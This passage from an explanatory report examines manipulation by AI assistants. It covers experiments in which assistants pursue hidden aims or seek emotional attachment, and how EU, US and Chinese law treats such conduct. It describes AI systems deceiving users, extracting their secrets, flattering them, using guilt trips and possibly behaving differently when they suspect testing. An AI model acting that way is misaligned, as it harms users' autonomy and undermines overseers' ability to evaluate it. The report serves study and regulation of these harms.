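*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included several of the same researchers, then tested whether users could resist the tactics if they saw them. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden aim. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM.

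After the assistant's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A tag under each affected reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. If the user clicked the reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's aim, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). DISARM users also trusted the assistant's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among people with the ordinary window.

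This is a much better result than the Cornell researchers got with general warnings before or after the task. DISARM marked the passage while the person was reading it, which is close to what Williams-Ceci had suggested. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that timing explains the better result.

After reading that a chatbot was manipulating them, some people may also have been unwilling to admit that it worked, which could explain part of the gap. Every participant talked to a manipulative assistant, so the experiment can't show whether frequent tags would make people reject good advice from an honest one.

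Even with the tags, users challenged the assistant's motives in fewer than one in twenty messages. They argued with the content of its advice about six times as often, and in 40.5% of messages they carried on without resisting. Users who did so more often also moved further towards the hidden aim, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

A bigger obstacle to using DISARM in real products is that it didn't detect manipulation. Before writing each reply, the assistant had to choose any tactic and aim it would use, and the interface displayed that choice. A company that wanted to hide its assistant's manipulation would not supply this information. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human raters agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly more than chance would produce. The experiment is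 good evidence that specific disclosure can protect people, but such disclosure requires someone to know the assistant's tactic and aim.

### Deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking

Belief change is only one thing to test for. The UK's AI Security Institute divides a model's ability to influence people into three parts, which Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, defines:

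- Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user.
- Persuasion is directly convincing users to adopt a belief or take an action. This is broader than persuasion as defined earlier, because it doesn't require reasons that the person can inspect.
- Relationship-seeking is producing replies that encourage users to treat the model as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions.

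The three often occur together. A model might use what it has learned from a friendly relationship to make a more effective argument.

A test for one can easily miss the others. In the institute's work on deception, 16,000 people played games in which they had a reason to withhold information from an AI. The models were better than humans at getting secrets out of the players. Checking the facts in an assistant's answers wouldn't reveal that ability.

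It wouldn't reveal relationship-seeking either. In a month-long trial with 3,500 people, the institute's researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship. People wanted more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less, and they became most attached to models that sought a relationship moderately. Emotional conversations improved their mood at first but brought no lasting benefit to their well-being or social lives. These findings are relevant to OpenAI's promise about time on the site, because users who keep coming back may not be benefiting.

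Gausen describes five ways to test for influence, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Check whether the model refuses requests to manipulate someone.
2. Have it talk to a simulated user over many turns.
3. Ask experts to try to provoke harmful influence.
4. Study records of real use.
5. Run a randomised trial with people.

The first two are the most common because developers can run them regularly. They can show that a model produced a guilt trip, but whether the guilt trip works depends on the user, the setting and how long the user has been talking to the model. Gausen therefore considers randomised trials the best test, and the failure of the text-based detectors in *The Hidden Puppet Master* supports this view.

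### What outside testers can miss

A tester can rarely detect a slant from a single answer. Suppose the pension provider's assistant would normally recommend the managed fund to 35% of customers, and a hidden instruction raises this to 40%. A tester would need about 1,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the instruction raised the figure to 55%, about 100 from each would be enough.

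The tester usually has only the version with the instruction, so they need another baseline, such as a rival assistant or the judgment of independent advisers. They would also miss an instruction that applied only to anxious customers unless some test accounts appeared to belong to such customers.

OpenAI has published a set of tests for the Model Spec that outsiders can use as a starting point. The tests aim to cover as many of the rules as possible with few examples, so they are better suited to finding clear violations than to detecting a lean of a few percentage points. Outsiders who test a model through OpenAI's service for software developers face another difficulty, because OpenAI may add system messages they can't see.

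Records of real use would solve some of these problems, but the companies hold them. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping logs in layers, with access based on a person's role, so that a regulator could investigate an incident without reading irrelevant private details. They add that effective oversight also requires the authority to intervene. A researcher with perfect logs could prove that an assistant was slanted but could not make the company change it without that authority.

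Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and some do say they suspect it. This doesn't prove the model changed its behaviour, but it makes a good result less reassuring. Testers can reduce the problem by making their questions look like ordinary use, as the Princeton team did when it asked about the election through people's own ChatGPT accounts.

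## Laws against manipulation by AI

Unlike outside testers, a regulator can force a company to change an assistant that manipulates its users, if a law covers the conduct. The broadest such law is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. The United States relies mostly on state laws about companion chatbots and on older consumer law, and China has rules for AI services that imitate people.

### What Article 5 bans

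Article 5 lists uses of AI that the EU forbids outright. One of them is manipulation, and a breach requires all of the following:

- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person then decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
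- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how regulators should interpret each element. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

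A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, like an image flashed too quickly to notice. A manipulative technique typically exploits a bias or a psychological weakness, and a deceptive one presents false or misleading information. Under the Act's preamble (the European Commission's *Recital 29*), a technique can count as manipulative even if the person notices it but can't resist it. Susser and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly, as influence that is hidden by nature.

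The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get good ratings in training. That could describe a model that learned to flatter its users, as GPT-4o did. The ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions against likely harm. A company that released a model without testing for a known fault would find that defence harder to use.

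The Commission borrows from EU consumer law to interpret what counts as distorting a decision. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the technique changed anyone's decision, only that it was likely to. The regulator usually considers the effect on an average member of the affected group, but if the system tailors its messages to one person, it can consider the effect on that person instead. Minor influence isn't enough. The Court of Justice has held in a consumer case that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

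The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The ban does not cover hidden influence that causes no significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. They may feel some discomfort, but quitting benefits their health. The chatbot is therefore lawful under Article 5, although Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation.

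The invented pension provider would probably break this law if it operated in the EU. Its assistant played on a customer's fears and left out the managed fund's charges. Otherwise, she might well have chosen the cheaper fund and ended up about £28,000 better off. The version that argued openly for the managed fund would be lawful, even if she lost the same amount.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. For example, it covers a system that targets people in poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory loans. Poverty, debt and unemployment can count as a specific situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely.

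### Penalties and enforcement so far

A breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Deployers are liable as well as developers, so a bank that adds a manipulative instruction to another company's model can't avoid liability by blaming the model. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission tells regulators to interpret the bans narrowly.

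The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. About a year later, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. That article gives August 2025 as the date the bans became enforceable, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's provisions on penalties took effect a year before those on market surveillance, which give authorities their powers to investigate. In May 2026 some countries were still choosing which authorities would enforce the bans.

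The Commission's AI Office also gained the power in August 2026 to demand documents, test models and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An official told Tech Policy Press that the office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), so early cases may end in promises rather than fines.

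The EU has been quicker to act on a more specific harm, the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In its May report, the European Commission concluded that Article 5 didn't cover systems that do this, because they don't manipulate the people in the pictures. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. A regulator can see this kind of breach by looking at the image, but to show manipulation it has to work out what a person would otherwise have decided.

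### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act also has rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how they can show that they have. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the code's safety chapter, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

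According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that these developers must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A developer has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again.

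The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It therefore covers small effects on many people and influence on officials, two concerns that Article 5 handles badly. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework in April 2025, but it signed the code a few months later and so agreed to assess the risk again. Google and Anthropic also signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

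But each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge the decision. The maximum fine, €15 million or 3% of turnover, is also lower than under Article 5. And tests before release can miss influence that builds up over weeks of use. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed using data on how people use the models to fill that gap.

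### Three situations under Article 5

The following table applies Article 5 to three situations. In the first, a drug company secretly pays to have an assistant favour its product when doctors choose between two equally good drugs. In the second, an assistant's ordinary answers lean slightly towards one political side. In the third, a companion app uses its customers' loneliness to keep them talking.

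| Element | Secret drug sponsor | Slight political slant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably present | Probably absent, unless someone hid an instruction | Present |
| Distorted decision | Arguable | Probably absent | Present if users become dependent |
| Significant harm | Absent if the drugs are equal | Absent | Present in serious cases |
| Likely result | Lawful under Article 5 | Lawful under Article 5 | Banned in serious cases |

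In the drug sponsor example, whether the Act prohibits the influence depends largely on harm. The advice misleads doctors, who believe it is independent when somebody has paid for it, and some will prescribe a drug they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. But if the drugs are equal, no patient is worse off. The result could change if the sponsored drug had worse side effects or cost the patient much more. Ordinary, labelled advertising like that of OpenEvidence, which has left the EU market, isn't manipulative in itself under the Act.

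EU consumer law can apply without significant harm, but it protects only consumers, and a doctor who prescribes a drug is acting as a professional. The EU's separate rules on medicines require drug advertising to doctors to be objective and not misleading, and a secretly sponsored recommendation would probably break them.

The political slant meets none of the legal elements. If it arose by accident in training, it's hard to call it a manipulative technique. The default history summaries moved readers' opinions by only 0.14 standard deviations, which a regulator could easily regard as minor. A deliberate hidden instruction would count as a manipulative technique, but a changed opinion still isn't a physical, psychological or financial harm. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm in this sense.

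In a public consultation, someone suggested that the EU also ban AI-generated personas that deliver political messages, but the European Commission judged that this didn't meet the threshold for a ban. The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence votes, but these won't apply until December 2027. They probably won't cover a general assistant that happens to lean one way, because it isn't intended to influence votes.

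The companion app is the most likely of the three to break the law. A plea that makes a lonely person feel guilty for leaving exploits an emotional weakness, and it doesn't matter that the person can see the plea. The European Commission gives an example of an unlawful companion app, which makes users emotionally dependent and so risks serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. It also gives an example of a lawful app, which has human-like features that make it more appealing but don't cause unhealthy attachment.

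Most real apps probably fall between these examples. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most effective reply to a goodbye kept people in the chat for less than two minutes, which no regulator would call significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of effects over months, such as messages from users who stopped sleeping or seeing friends. The case would be easier to make if the users were children, because the ban on exploiting age would apply and the Commission accepts less risk for them.

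People who are harmed can also sue. From 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules will treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that the company was careless. The rules cover medically recognised damage to mental health, which could matter for companion apps. They don't cover a changed vote or a biased prescription that did no harm.

### State laws on companion chatbots

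California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

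None of this stops a companion from begging its user to stay. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which slot machines use to keep people playing, but lawmakers removed the restriction. New York's law on companions, in force since November 2025, also relies on reminders and crisis procedures. These duties are easy to check. For example, an inspector can use the app for three hours and see whether it reminds them that they are talking to an AI. But several experiments found that knowing an answer came from an AI didn't make people less likely to be influenced by it.

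Washington State's HB 2225, introduced in 2026, targets AI companions that simulate loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation. It was not in force in December 2026. Because the bill names specific tactics, a transcript alone can show a breach, which makes a breach much easier to prove than under Article 5. But a company can switch to a tactic that isn't on the list, such as having the companion hint that it has something more to say.

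Since May 2025, Utah has barred mental health chatbots from promoting a product in conversation unless they clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsor. They also may not use what the user says to choose which advertisements to show. A similar rule for medical assistants would ban secret sponsorship by drug companies without anyone having to prove that a patient was harmed.

### The Federal Trade Commission and an older case

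The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. If a practice targets doctors, the FTC judges it by its likely effect on doctors, so US law protects them where EU consumer law does not. The FTC could clearly act against a company that secretly sold places in its assistant's answers while promising that the answers were independent.

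To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. But the statement largely excludes emotional harm, which makes it less useful against companion apps. Neither power applies easily to a political slant, because an opinion about a strike or a tax isn't a purchase, and US courts strongly protect political speech.

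In September 2025, as part of a study rather than a prosecution, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and earn money from companion chatbots. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The agency can use subpoenas to obtain system prompts and test results that outside researchers never see. But it usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop, and fine it if it disobeys.

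The closest precedent for the drug sponsor comes from outside AI law. Practice Fusion sold software for medical records, and an opioid maker paid it nearly $1 million to add alerts that would encourage doctors to prescribe more opioids. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. US law makes it a crime to accept payment for promoting drugs that federal health programmes cover, whether or not any patient is harmed. A company that took money to have its AI assistant recommend such drugs could break the same law.

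### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or make them dependent, and from using "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of talking, and companion services would have to let users leave when they asked.

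China's draft covers chatbots that make users feel guilty for leaving more clearly than Article 5 of the EU AI Act does, because it restricts the design itself and regulators don't have to wait for serious harm. But it gives officials wide discretion, since almost any popular product makes some people dependent. The same regulator enforces China's political limits on what chatbots can write, so the draft protects users from companies' influence but not from the government's.

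| Law | In force in December 2026? | Must someone prove harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Yes, since February 2025; full enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Yes; the AI Office can impose fines since August 2026 | No, but the developer must assess the risk |
| California's SB 243 | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, to sue for damages |
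| FTC powers | Yes | Not for deception; substantial injury for unfairness |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Yes, since July 2026 | Not for the limits on design in the draft |
| General duty of loyalty for assistants | No | Not if it followed the traditional rule for trustees |

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees know more than the people they serve, and they hold those people's secrets, so many countries legally require them to put those people's interests first. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies have similar power over their users and should have similar duties. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) developed the idea for personal data. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applied it to AI systems, which may seem to work for the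 user while serving the company that built them.

The proposed duty of loyalty suits assistants better than it suits social networks, because people often tell an assistant things they would tell a doctor and assume that nobody has paid for its advice. The duty would make that assumption legally enforceable.

It would also change what has to be proved. A trustee who secretly profits from their position may have to hand over the profit even if the client lost nothing. Under the same rule, the drug sponsor's assistant would be in breach as soon as it took the money and hid the payment, however good the drug was. A court could take the payment away. The pension provider could still recommend its own fund, but only if it disclosed its interest and the recommendation was reasonable for that customer.

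The best evidence of a breach would usually be documents, such as a contract with a sponsor, a system prompt, or an internal test showing that a guilt trip kept users online. Without those, an investigator could ask the assistant the same questions with and without the suspect instruction. Jenkins and colleagues argue that manipulation and sycophancy by an AI agent should count as breaches, as security failures do. They say such breaches can be hard to trace because an investigator needs to know which version of the model produced an answer, what data it used and who approved its settings, and because a biased search result early in a task can affect every later step.

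One objection is that companies already have duties to other people. Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen (2019) argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that a company can't be loyal to its users if its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. This objection is stronger against a social network funded by targeted advertising than against an assistant funded by subscriptions. Lawyers also owe loyalty to their clients even though law firms have owners. But a hospital's assistant has to serve both the hospital and the patient, and the law would have to settle whose interests come first.

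It isn't always clear what a duty of loyalty requires. An assistant would flatter users if it simply did what they wanted, and could become overbearing if it decided what was good for them. Human professionals deal with this partly by asking questions and getting to know a client over time. A duty that covered only undisclosed payments and tactics that exploit a user's weakness would avoid most of the problem.

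Free speech protections are a serious obstacle to these laws in the United States, because a court might treat an assistant's answers as the developer's speech and strike down rules about their content. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined to rule that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court decided the question. A duty to disclose sponsors should be easier to defend than a duty to be politically balanced, because it concerns money and doesn't require a judge to decide which views are fair.

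A duty of loyalty would also cost companies money, because they would have to keep records, separate advertising from advice and insure themselves against lawsuits. OpenAI or Google could afford this more easily than a small company that builds on their models, and free services might start to charge. A duty that applied only to advice on health, money, law and emotional crises would cost less and cover the subjects where people are most vulnerable. But it would do little about an accidental political slant, because a developer that has nothing to gain from the slant hasn't been disloyal.

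### When the harm is too small to prove

Most of these laws work best when someone can identify a person who was badly hurt, but the influence measured in experiments is often spread thinly over many people. Suppose a sponsored drug works as well as its rival but costs €120 a year more, and its advertisement changes 126 recommendations in every 1,000, as in the Mount Sinai experiment. The extra €120 is hardly significant harm to each patient or insurer affected, but over a million recommendations the total is about €15 million a year.

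The European Commission tells regulators in its guidelines to consider how many people a practice affects, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Affecting more people can therefore make a serious harm worse, but apparently can't make many small harms count as a significant one. The preamble's reference to harm that accumulates over time could help a person whom an app slowly makes dependent, but it wouldn't help if a million people each lost a little.

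Harm from political influence is even harder to prove, because it can't be measured in money. If an assistant's hidden slant swung a close election, no voter could prove that it had changed their mind. Researchers would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as 0.034 SD, the size measured in the study of stealth persuasion. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could easily run that experiment, but outsiders rarely could.

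Lawmakers can avoid the problem by banning a practice regardless of its effect, as Utah did with hidden advertisements in mental health chatbots. This works for practices that are easy to define, such as secret payments, but not for unintended slant. For unintended slant, lawmakers could shift the burden of proof to the developer. When the Commission explained "significant harm", it cited court rulings on nature conservation. In one, about cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, the Court of Justice held that authorities could permit the fishing only if there was no reasonable scientific doubt that the site would be unharmed.

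That standard would be impossible to meet if applied strictly to assistants, since no test can rule out every small effect on opinion. A more practical version would set a limit, such as a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in opinion on major political issues, and require large developers to show that their default answers stay below it. Developers could test this on paid volunteers instead of secretly experimenting on their users. Regulators would still have to choose the issues and the baseline, which would give them some influence too.
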